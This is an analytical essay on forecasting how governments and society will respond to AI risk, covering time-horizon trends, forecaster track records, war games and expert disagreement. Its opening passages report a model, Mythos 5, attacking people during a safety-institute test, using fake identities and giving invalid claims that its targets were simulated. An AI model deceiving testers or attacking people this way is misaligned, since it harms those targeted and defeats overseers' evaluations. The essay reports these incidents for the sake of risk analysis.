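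Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by recreating the episode. The researchers found that the model gave invalid reasons for its belief, and that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model appears to think that nothing is real, because testers could otherwise dismiss almost any alarming result as a misunderstanding.

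The technical response was quick. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute noticed the incident on 28 July and disclosed it on 4 August. The institute then strengthened the barriers around its tests, improved its monitoring and, in October, published its investigation. Anthropic also published an investigation, in which it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

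The political consequences are harder to trace. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on the day the institute noticed the problem, a week before the public knew, so the incident cannot explain it. In September a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would pursue a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. But Business Quarter reported in December that he had indicated international principles should come before a British bill. The test may have influenced some of these statements, but four months later it had not led to a new law.

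### Two readings of the record

On a hopeful reading, commitments are growing along with attention. In November 2022 neither the EU nor California had binding rules for the developers of the most advanced models, and both now do. American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at three summits in 2026, and heads of leading companies have asked for a slowdown. This happened without an AI disaster that killed large numbers of people, so such a disaster isn't necessary for AI to reach a summit agenda.

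The sceptical reading is that governments have issued more declarations while AI development has continued. Of the laws described here, only the EU's lets a regulator take one of the most advanced models off the market because of its risks, and the EU cannot stop a company from training that model in California. Biden's order ended with his presidency. The US and China have accepted no limit that either could verify. The strongest evidence against the pessimists would be a government imposing a lasting and costly restriction on its own leading developers, and the record does not yet include one.

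The lack of such limits should make a forecaster less confident that governments will eventually impose them, but only modestly, because even governments that were going to act would probably not have done so yet. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that governments are slowly building up to real limits and that they will never go beyond talk. She thinks there was a 30% chance of seeing a binding limit on development by now if the first view is right, and a 5% chance if the second is. Having seen none, she should lower her confidence in the first view from 50% to about 42%.

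The Congress that meets in January 2027 could provide stronger evidence by passing a law that lets the government block dangerous training. Such a law would burden American companies most, and Trump would have to sign it or Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override his veto.

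## How far the judgment can be separated from technical assumptions

Whether Congress could find two-thirds majorities for an AI law is a question about Congress, and a specialist in neural networks has no obvious advantage in answering it. This suggests an argument for separating the forecast of society's response from the technical part of a risk estimate:

- whether states act against a danger is a political question;
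- training in machine learning gives no skill at political questions;
- so on this part of the estimate, AI researchers deserve no special deference.

A reader who accepts the argument can keep a researcher's *d*, use a different *r*, and reach a very different estimate of the risk without disputing anything the researcher knows about AI.

### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for whether states act, but *r* is the chance of an adequate response, and adequacy is partly a technical matter. A political scientist might correctly forecast that Congress will require an off switch for every AI agent, but engineers would have to judge whether the switch would work on a system that was trying to avoid it. Schubert's list of conditions for sleepwalking, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, also mixes political and technical questions. He sorts the conditions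 into those that stop people noticing a disaster in time and those that stop them acting after they notice. Each group contains at least one technical condition, since a catastrophe can arrive too fast and a problem can turn out harder than it looked.

Some pessimists say they hardly need a political forecast. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues argued in 2023 that the case for expecting catastrophe relies mostly on how hard and strange the technical problem is, and only on weak claims about society. One such claim is that if fifty large companies could use dangerous AI, at least one would. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 92%. On this view, even a panicked ban that delayed superintelligence from 2035 to 2055 would probably not prevent catastrophe, because the technical problem would remain.

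Schubert saw a tension between being unsure how society will respond and being nearly certain of disaster. The two are compatible if the necessary response is large enough. A forecaster who thinks *r* is between zero and 10% and puts *d* at 90% gets a risk between 81% and 90%. But she needs a reason to cap *r* at 10%, and the example of the fifty companies does not provide one, because the companies would not decide independently. One rule adopted in both Washington and Beijing could restrain most of them at once, and whether the two governments would adopt it is a political question.

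The second premise is roughly true of legislatures and armies but less true of companies, which also respond to dangerous AI. An AI developer's employees know how it decides to release a model and what its latest tests found, and outsiders may never learn either. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, had unusual access when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Employees' advantage here comes from access, though, and they also have reasons to think well of their employer.

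Technical knowledge does not guarantee good probabilities, even on technical subjects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 kinds of AI risk apart, but it notes that the specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a trial of whether access to language models made people better at laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. These findings are a reason to defer less to technical experts on *d* as well, but they do not make *r* any easier to separate from *d*.

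### The lead-time condition

The main objection to separating the two is that a government's response depends on technical facts. These include how much time there is to act, whether the danger is visible, whether investigators can trace harm to AI, and whether anyone has a fix. Time is the easiest of them to put into a formula. A response can prevent a catastrophe only if

lead time > time to notice + time to decide + time to enforce

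where the lead time runs from the first clear sign of danger to the point after which acting no longer helps. Meeting the condition is not enough, since a weak law can arrive in good time and still fail.

Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) give a similar condition in *Climate tipping points*. They define urgency as the time people need to react divided by the time left to intervene, and write that if the ratio is above one, "we have lost control". They thought the time left to prevent some tipping points might already be close to zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years. They added that people might still control how fast the damage builds up. A late response to AI could likewise limit the harm from misuse, but it is hard to see what it would achieve against a system that nobody could stop.

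The best available measure of AI's speed of improvement is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double about 6.7 times (24 ÷ 3.6) during a two-year legislative process, growing roughly 100-fold. The table applies the same rate to some real responses, although AI was not improving this fast when most of them happened.

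| Response | Time taken | Doublings at the 2026 rate | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| California suspends Cruise's permits after an accident | 22 days | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Governments adopt two conventions after Chernobyl | 5 months | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| A legislature passes a typical major law (hypothetical) | 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |
| EU duties for general-purpose models take effect, counting from ChatGPT's release | 32 months | 8.9 | 475 times |

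In November 2026 the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, the horizon would be about 70 hours after five months (less than two working weeks) and about 2,700 hours after two years (about 16 months of full-time work). A law that took two years to pass would then regulate systems that could do more than a year's work, though legislators had begun by discussing systems that could do a few days' work.

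The hundredfold figure depends heavily on the doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate of the long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months, and at seven months a two-year process spans only an elevenfold increase. The trend seems fairly robust to how one analyses the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Changing 3.6 months by 10% either way would still give an increase of between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

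#### What the example leaves out

A model's danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. A model that can complete a year-long software project is not a hundred times as likely to cause a catastrophe as one that can complete a four-day project. The danger may depend on whether the model has a single ability, such as breaking into other computers and copying itself onto them. That ability could appear in the first month of the debate or not at all. The danger also depends on the safeguards the developer has added in the meantime.

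The measure has limits even as a guide to ability. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main developers warned that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. He also wrote that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over, and that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond half an hour, the relationship between task length and difficulty looks steadier, but it may not hold for tasks that take a year.

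Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, and requiring 80% success, he finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so AI would reach any given horizon on real work only 18 months later than extrapolated, and a two-year law would still span a hundredfold increase. Naam also says the gap is growing, which is more damaging to the example because it means that the horizon on real work is doubling more slowly.

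The time governments take to respond can also change. Governments decided on lockdowns within days once hospitals began to fill, and an AI accident could shorten a two-year process in the same way. How early governments notice a danger depends partly on law. If the danger first shows up in a company's private tests, the company learns of it before anyone else and has more time to respond. A rule requiring developers to report such results quickly would give governments more time, even if AI development didn't slow down.

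### Dividing the forecast between experts

The reply to this objection is that technical experts can supply the lead time while other people forecast the response conditional on it. Suppose AI researchers think there is a 50% chance that the lead time will be about six months, a 30% chance that it will be two years and a 20% chance that it will be five. Political forecasters, who need no opinion about any of that, put the chance of an adequate response at 5% if governments have six months, 30% if they have two years and 60% if they have five. Then

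*r* = 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 23.5%

If the researchers later swap the weights they gave to six months and five years, *r* rises to 40%, even though the political forecasters have not changed their forecasts. Anyone who accepts this method should defer to AI researchers on the weights, as far as they have earned it, but not on the percentages the weights multiply.

Researchers have begun to ask forecasters what they would expect to follow from hypothetical technical results. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) gave eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters several hypothetical test results and asked them to predict how much AI progress would speed up and how that would affect society. In the laboratory study, forecasters said that if a future trial found that language models made people five times as successful, they would expect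 the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double.

Forecasters could be asked to assume that by July 2028 METR has reported that a public model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person six months, and that no AI incident has killed more than 100 people. They would then estimate the chance that by July 2029 an American agency will have the legal power to stop a company from training a model. Someone who studies Congress can answer without knowing how models are trained, and the wording leaves little room for argument about who was right. Asking the same question but assuming that an incident did kill more than 100 people would show how much the forecaster thinks visible harm matters.

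Forecasts on such questions can be scored only if the condition comes true, so a set of ten alternative scenarios may yield only one usable result. Even with a forecast of whether an agency would have a particular power, someone with technical knowledge still has to judge whether using it would prevent the catastrophe. The work therefore passes from technical experts to political forecasters and back.

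### Where capability and response affect each other

Separating political judgment from technical assumptions works less well for lead time, because political decisions can change it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which makes it the kind of technical input the separation requires. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also urges companies and governments to pause, and if any of them do, the forecast no longer describes the time available.

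Their forecast also shows how unstable a technical input can be. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their minds most, because they inferred from it that AI progress had already reached 1.7 times its earlier pace. Even under their most aggressive model, the probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been below 4%. A political forecaster who had relied on the August figures would have had to redo the forecast in November.

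A weak early response can make time for a stronger one. Suppose the lead time is 12 months and an adequate law takes 24. Two months in, a government issues an emergency order that slows AI progress to a third of its speed. The remaining ten months become 30, and the law arrives with eight months to spare. If the order had only halved the speed, the law would have been two months late. Alarm can also shorten the lead time, if rival governments react by spending heavily to speed up development.

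Feedback of this kind can make the answer to a conditional question misleading. Suppose governments are equally likely to be cautious or permissive about AI, and cautious ones slow development. Models reach the six-month milestone by 2028 in 20% of the futures with cautious governments and in 80% of those with permissive ones. Cautious governments have a 60% chance of passing a strict law afterwards, and permissive ones a 10% chance, whether or not models have reached the milestone. The overall chance of a strict law is 35%, but it is only 20% in the futures where models reach the milestone, because four-fifths of those futures have permissive governments. Reaching the milestone has no effect on governments in this example, yet the lower figure could lead a reader to conclude that powerful AI makes them less willing to act.

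One remedy is to specify the policy as well as the capability in a question's condition, so that forecasters do not have to guess what governments did along the way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends asking how AI progress would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, which makes politics the condition and technology the thing to be forecast. A group of AI and policy experts could alternate between the two directions, with one side forecasting the next three months of AI progress and the other the next three months of policy, each knowing what the other had just assumed. The group would have to choose a handful of paths to work through, because even two outcomes for capability and two for policy in each quarter produce 65,536 paths over two years.

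## Who forecasts political, military and public reactions well

The best evidence that someone can predict what governments will do next is a record of scored forecasts on similar questions, and a job title is a poor guide. Researchers have collected such records for elections, borders, public attitudes and epidemics, but few cover more than five years.

### Political events

Philip Tetlock began the best-known study in the 1980s and published it as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. He gathered roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10, according to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of the book.

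Specialists forecast their own subjects little better than experts from other fields did. They also struggled to beat a formula that assumed leaders, policies and economic conditions would change as often as they had before. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject some commentators' claim that this proved experts are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. The study also didn't show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because it had no results for such forecasts. Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory. This is a reason to be cautious about estimates of *r* derived from a single account of politics.

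Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of hundreds of events, most of which would be settled within a year. Accuracy improved when the organisers trained people in probability, let them work in teams, and grouped the best 2% of forecasters from the first year together. The training taught people to start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events. Forecasters were overconfident by only about three percentage points.

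Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) record the argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on the choice of reference class, as a reply to the many people who doubt that anyone can assign a probability to a unique event. A society's response to a dangerous AI system has few close precedents, but forecasters can draw on thousands when they estimate whether Congress will pass a particular bill within a year.

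Government analysts have done well too. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their main fault was underconfidence. Most of their forecasts concerned events abroad. Ministers and civil servants rarely publish probabilities for their own government's decisions, so outsiders can't score them. Good intelligence about an attacker does not guarantee a good forecast of how the defenders will react. In early 2022, American officials correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, but many expected Kyiv to fall within days.

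#### Political scientists and bad news

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly asks hundreds of colleagues how likely various political events are. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared their answers with what happened for 69 events that would be bad for democracy. On average the experts gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% occurred. When an individual expert gave an event more than a 90% chance, it happened 61% of the time. Specialists in American politics were the most accurate, but even they overstated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points.

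Little's analysis improved these forecasts considerably without any new information. The experts' individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Using the median forecast for each event improved the score to 0.17, and correcting that median for the experts' usual pessimism improved it to 0.10. The correction will probably work less well on new events, because it was derived from the same 69 events used to score it. It did move one later forecast in the right direction. The experts' median estimate of the chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, by June 2025 was 50%. The correction lowered this to 14%, and she kept her job.

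Such a correction also assumes that bad events will stay as rare as they were. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 threats to American democracy on a list for 2025 and 2026, or about 30%, had happened by July 2026. Months remained in that period, although the list contains different events from Little's.

#### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock also ran a small test over a much longer period. In 1988 he asked 13 people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he asked 34 people the same question. The second group also forecast, for 40 cases, whether borders would move or regions would secede. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score all these answers.

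Specialists in nuclear weapons forecast the nuclear questions more accurately than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a formula that used the actual frequency of such changes, which the forecasters didn't have. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply raising more alarms. Specialists had no advantage on borders and secession, where they scored 0.097 and everyone else scored 0.092.

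One plausible reason for the difference is that building a bomb usually takes a country years of work at reactors or enrichment plants, which specialists can follow, while a war can move a border in weeks. If so, specialists may be more useful for forecasting a law that has to pass through committees than an emergency order.

These results are encouraging but fragile. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, and participants spent about a minute on each country. They could give probabilities only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

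### Public attitudes and behaviour

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative tested how well social scientists could forecast twelve measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party and racial bias. In May 2020 the organisers gave 86 teams 39 months of past data and asked for monthly forecasts for the coming year. They compared these forecasts with those from 802 members of the public and from three simple formulas, such as the past average and a straight-line trend.

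The scientists beat the public on four of the twelve measures, and beat all three formulas on only one. In a second tournament in November, 120 teams forecast again with six more months of data. The scientists beat all three formulas on five measures, but did worse than a straight-line projection on political polarisation. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second, which suggests that luck mattered a lot. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

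The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to forecast, but the result still suggests that forecasts of public concern about AI should start with the trend in the polls. However, the tournaments measured attitudes, which are a limited guide to how people would behave in a sudden crisis.

Forecasts of deaths in an epidemic provide some evidence of how well people predict behaviour, because the number of deaths depends partly on what people and governments do. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists, statisticians and doctors, and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020. The median expert predicted 30,000 deaths from COVID-19 in the UK by the end of the year, and the median layperson predicted 20,000. The official count was 75,346.

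For each of four questions, participants also gave a range that they were 75% sure contained the answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain about three of the four answers, but the experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8 and the laypeople's about 0.5. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, so these results do not show how well the government's own advisers would have done. The results also don't distinguish errors about the virus from errors about the response. An expert who understood the virus perfectly in April could still have predicted far too few deaths if they assumed that ministers would act quickly against a second wave.

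People sometimes forecast the short-run course of an epidemic better than mathematical models do. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three studies in which people tended to beat the models at predicting cases. In the two studies that covered COVID-19, the models were better at predicting deaths. This may be because deaths mostly follow from past infections, while new cases depend more on what people and governments are about to do, which a person can learn from the news.

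### Government action on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has so far tested technical forecasts much more than political ones. Its 38 resolved questions cover subjects such as AI benchmarks, bioweapons and renewable energy. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

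Across all 38 questions, individual participants were no more accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament.

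The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). One of its questions is directly about the societal response. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030, and the median expert gave it a 25% chance by 2028.

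Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to new EU powers due to start in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and events tested the forecast almost immediately. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that on 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on one model, Fable 5, on 30 June, after Anthropic improved its safeguards. The restrictions did not count for the LEAP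 question, because the models were already public. But on 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

Whether a request counts as a restriction depends on the question's exact wording. If it does count, the experts probably expected a restriction too late, since a 25% chance by 2028 is roughly 1% a month and the event came in the first month. One surprise is not enough to discredit the panel, but it shows that forecasters can correctly expect a government to act and still write a question that doesn't fit the action it takes.

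LEAP also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, which could trigger a response. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%, while the public's forecast was 35%. Superforecasters therefore considered a serious accident slightly more likely than experts did, although in 2022 they had given much lower estimates of extinction. They may expect societies to respond to the accident, or they may doubt that AI could kill nearly everyone even if nobody responded, but we can't tell which from these two forecasts.

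Some groups combine political and forecasting skill. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy whether the government would lead a project to build advanced AI. Participants saw data on comparable past innovations, discussed the question and gave estimates, which the organisers combined. This method applies several lessons from the earlier tournaments, but the eleven participants' accuracy on this question has not yet been shown.

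### AI systems and prediction markets

AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-run questions. In early 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI systems on 99 questions about politics, law, business, sport and other subjects, with all answers due by May. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question on the platform's scale, which could be due to chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system, though stronger models have appeared since.

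In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* went further, using the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), half of the benchmark's questions come automatically from sources such as economic and financial data series. A system that forecasts next month's share prices well may not forecast a vote in Congress equally well.

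Bright Line Watch provides a more relevant comparison. In July its experts rated American democracy at 60 out of 100. Human forecasters on Metaculus expected that rating to fall to 51 by the end of 2026, while two AI systems expected 56. One result will not settle whether the humans or the AI systems forecast better. The humans had an advantage on some of the group's other questions, because Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares AI forecasts from June and July with Metaculus probabilities from 11 August, when people had seen several more weeks of news.

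Prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, are hard to beat over short periods. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that by August, 442 AI and human forecasters had scored worse than that price and none had clearly beaten it. But markets have no special advantage over a well-run survey. In a Good Judgment Project experiment, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that a market was more accurate than the simple average of people's stated probabilities, but less accurate than an average that gave more weight to forecasters with better records.

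Markets are much less suitable for forecasting AI catastrophes. A bet on what governments will do by 2050 ties up money for decades, and nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet on human extinction. A market on whether Congress will pass an AI safety law in 2027 avoids both problems, though it still needs enough traders.

### War games

Armed forces have never faced a major AI crisis, so researchers and governments use war games to explore how militaries might react. RAND's AI exercises use the "Day After" format, which RAND developed in the 1990s for nuclear crises. Players respond to a simulated emergency, then discuss how governments could better prepare for one.

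Games can expose weaknesses in a government's plans. If the players in every session ask who has the legal authority to disconnect a foreign company's data centre, and no official in the room knows, the government has found a gap, however unlikely the scenario was. Games can also bring up options that a single analyst would miss.

In Intelligence Rising, a game that Cambridge researchers helped develop, teams play governments and leading AI companies through several simulated years of AI progress. Each team decides what to build and whom to cooperate with. In a 2024 review of 43 games, the organisers reported that races between teams made the game world less stable, and that rivals often reached agreements that were hard to maintain. The facilitators who made these observations had also judged the effects of the players' moves, so the findings partly reflect their own views of AI and politics.

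How often teams race in a game depends on the starting conditions the designers chose, so racing in 30 of 40 games doesn't mean that the chance of a real race is 75%. Suppose that teams reach an agreement in 80% of games in which they know AI caused a disaster, but in only 20% of games in which the cause is unclear. If an organiser runs equal numbers of both, half the games will end in agreement. If the cause is clear in nine games out of ten, 74% will. To get a probability for the real world, a forecaster would need to know how often the cause of a real disaster would be clear, which they can't learn from the games.

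The number of games is also usually small. RAND has run each of its AI scenarios only about six times on average. If five of six groups recommended shutting down a system, the true rate among similar groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to more than 99%. That range assumes the sessions are independent, which they are not if the same facilitators run them or the players have discussed earlier ones.

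Role-play has nevertheless predicted some real decisions. In a 2002 study, Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, mostly disputes over pay or business, and asked them to choose the actual outcome from a list. People who simply used their judgment were right 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. When groups acted out the conflicts, 64% of their decisions matched the real ones. Acting out a dispute may help people see how one side's move provokes the other. But Green used real conflicts whose outcomes he knew, while designers of AI games have to invent the technology, the crisis and most of the consequences.

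### Where the records stop

| Group | Tested on | Usual horizon | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political scientists | Threats to American democracy | Months to a few years | Responses to new technologies |
| Country and subject specialists | Leaders, policies, borders, nuclear status | Up to 5 years; 25 in one small study | Crises without precedent |
| Social scientists | Public attitudes | 1 year | Behaviour in a sudden emergency |
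| Superforecasters | World politics, AI benchmarks | Under 1 year; about 3 for AI | Decades-ahead forecasts of government action |
| Prediction markets | Elections and other quickly settled events | Under 1 year | Distant or catastrophic outcomes |
| Officials and intelligence analysts | Mostly events abroad | Often under 1 year | Their own government's decisions |
| AI systems | Mixed short-run questions | Weeks or months | Separate scores for AI policy |

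No group has a track record of forecasting unprecedented crises decades ahead, and an ordinary track record could favour the wrong people. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other participants gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for the following century, 40% and 42%, so trusting the specialists more would barely change a reader's view of the longer run.

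The choice of scoring rule affects how much such a failure counts. Suppose two people forecast every year for ten years whether a government will halt the training of an AI model. One always says 1%, the other always says 10%, and a halt happens in one of the years. The first forecaster scores better in each of the other nine years. Over all ten, the second is slightly ahead, with an average Brier score of 0.090 against 0.098 (lower is better under both rules discussed here). The gap is wider under the logarithmic rule, at 0.33 against 0.47, because that rule heavily penalises giving a tiny probability to something that happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic rule for catastrophic risks, because societies lose far more from a missed disaster than from a false alarm.

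More evidence will arrive slowly. The next group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament will resolve in 2030, and researchers cannot score Tetlock's hundred-year forecasts of nuclear war until 2097.

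## Whether AI researchers misjudge the response

If AI researchers consistently expect too little from governments and companies, their *r* is too low and their estimates of catastrophe are too high. Readers could then adjust those estimates, much as Little adjusted political scientists' forecasts of threats to democracy. But that requires a record of errors that mostly run in one direction, and nobody has compiled one for AI researchers. The most detailed evidence comes from 22 people who argued about AI risk in the spring of 2023.

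### The 2023 study

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran to find out why its earlier tournament had changed so few minds. The organisers recruited two groups of eleven. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

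For eight weeks the groups debated on a private forum and in paired video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their forecasts hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

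Most of the written disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful enough, whether it would have goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and whether society's response would be adequate. One skeptic compared society to an immune system that reacts to each harm. A concerned participant answered that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change had fallen short, and that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. The same participant argued that a company might accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a larger chance of great wealth, because it would keep the wealth while everyone shared the risk.

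Disagreement about the response can explain only part of the gap. Suppose both groups had put *d* at 20% and the concerned group had expected no adequate response at all. The skeptics would then have had to think an adequate response 99.4% likely to arrive at 0.12%. In fact, the groups disagreed widely about the technology. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

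### Signs that researchers expected too little

Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave society's reaction as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention to AI risk had grown and many leading figures had signed a statement about it. Another went from 25% to 20% because people had taken the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking about regulation, and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model".

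That admission is the study's clearest case of what Schubert calls sleepwalk bias. The participant had left regulation out, rather than considering it and judging it weak. If *d* stayed the same, adding regulation lowered the estimated risk by a seventh. Other concerned participants may have made the same omission. In the survey at the end of the project, some skeptics named society's response as their main disagreement with the concerned group, but no concerned participant named policy.

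These revisions are weaker evidence than they look. The six estimates fell by a total of 55 percentage points. The three participants who cited society's reaction account for 38 of those points, but one of them accounts for 30. All three were also responding to the same surprise, in the few months just after OpenAI released GPT-4, so their revisions are not independent. Some of the good news also did not last. The participant who moved to 18% expected both the EU and the United States to adopt useful rules. The EU did, but President Biden's order on AI safety lasted only until January 2025.

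Two skeptics also changed their minds about the response, in opposite directions. One ended at 2% instead of 3%, partly because regulation seemed likely to restrict open-source AI and slow the technology down. The other moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, partly because AI might become so useful that people would be less willing to regulate it.

The two groups differed more on a survey question about deployment. Participants estimated the probability that by 2100 somebody would develop powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but that people would not use it widely. The median estimate was 20.4% among skeptics and 4% among concerned participants. These estimates don't isolate how much restraint each group expects in response to danger, since the question covered non-deployment "because of coordinated human decisions, prohibitive costs to deployment,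 or some other reason".

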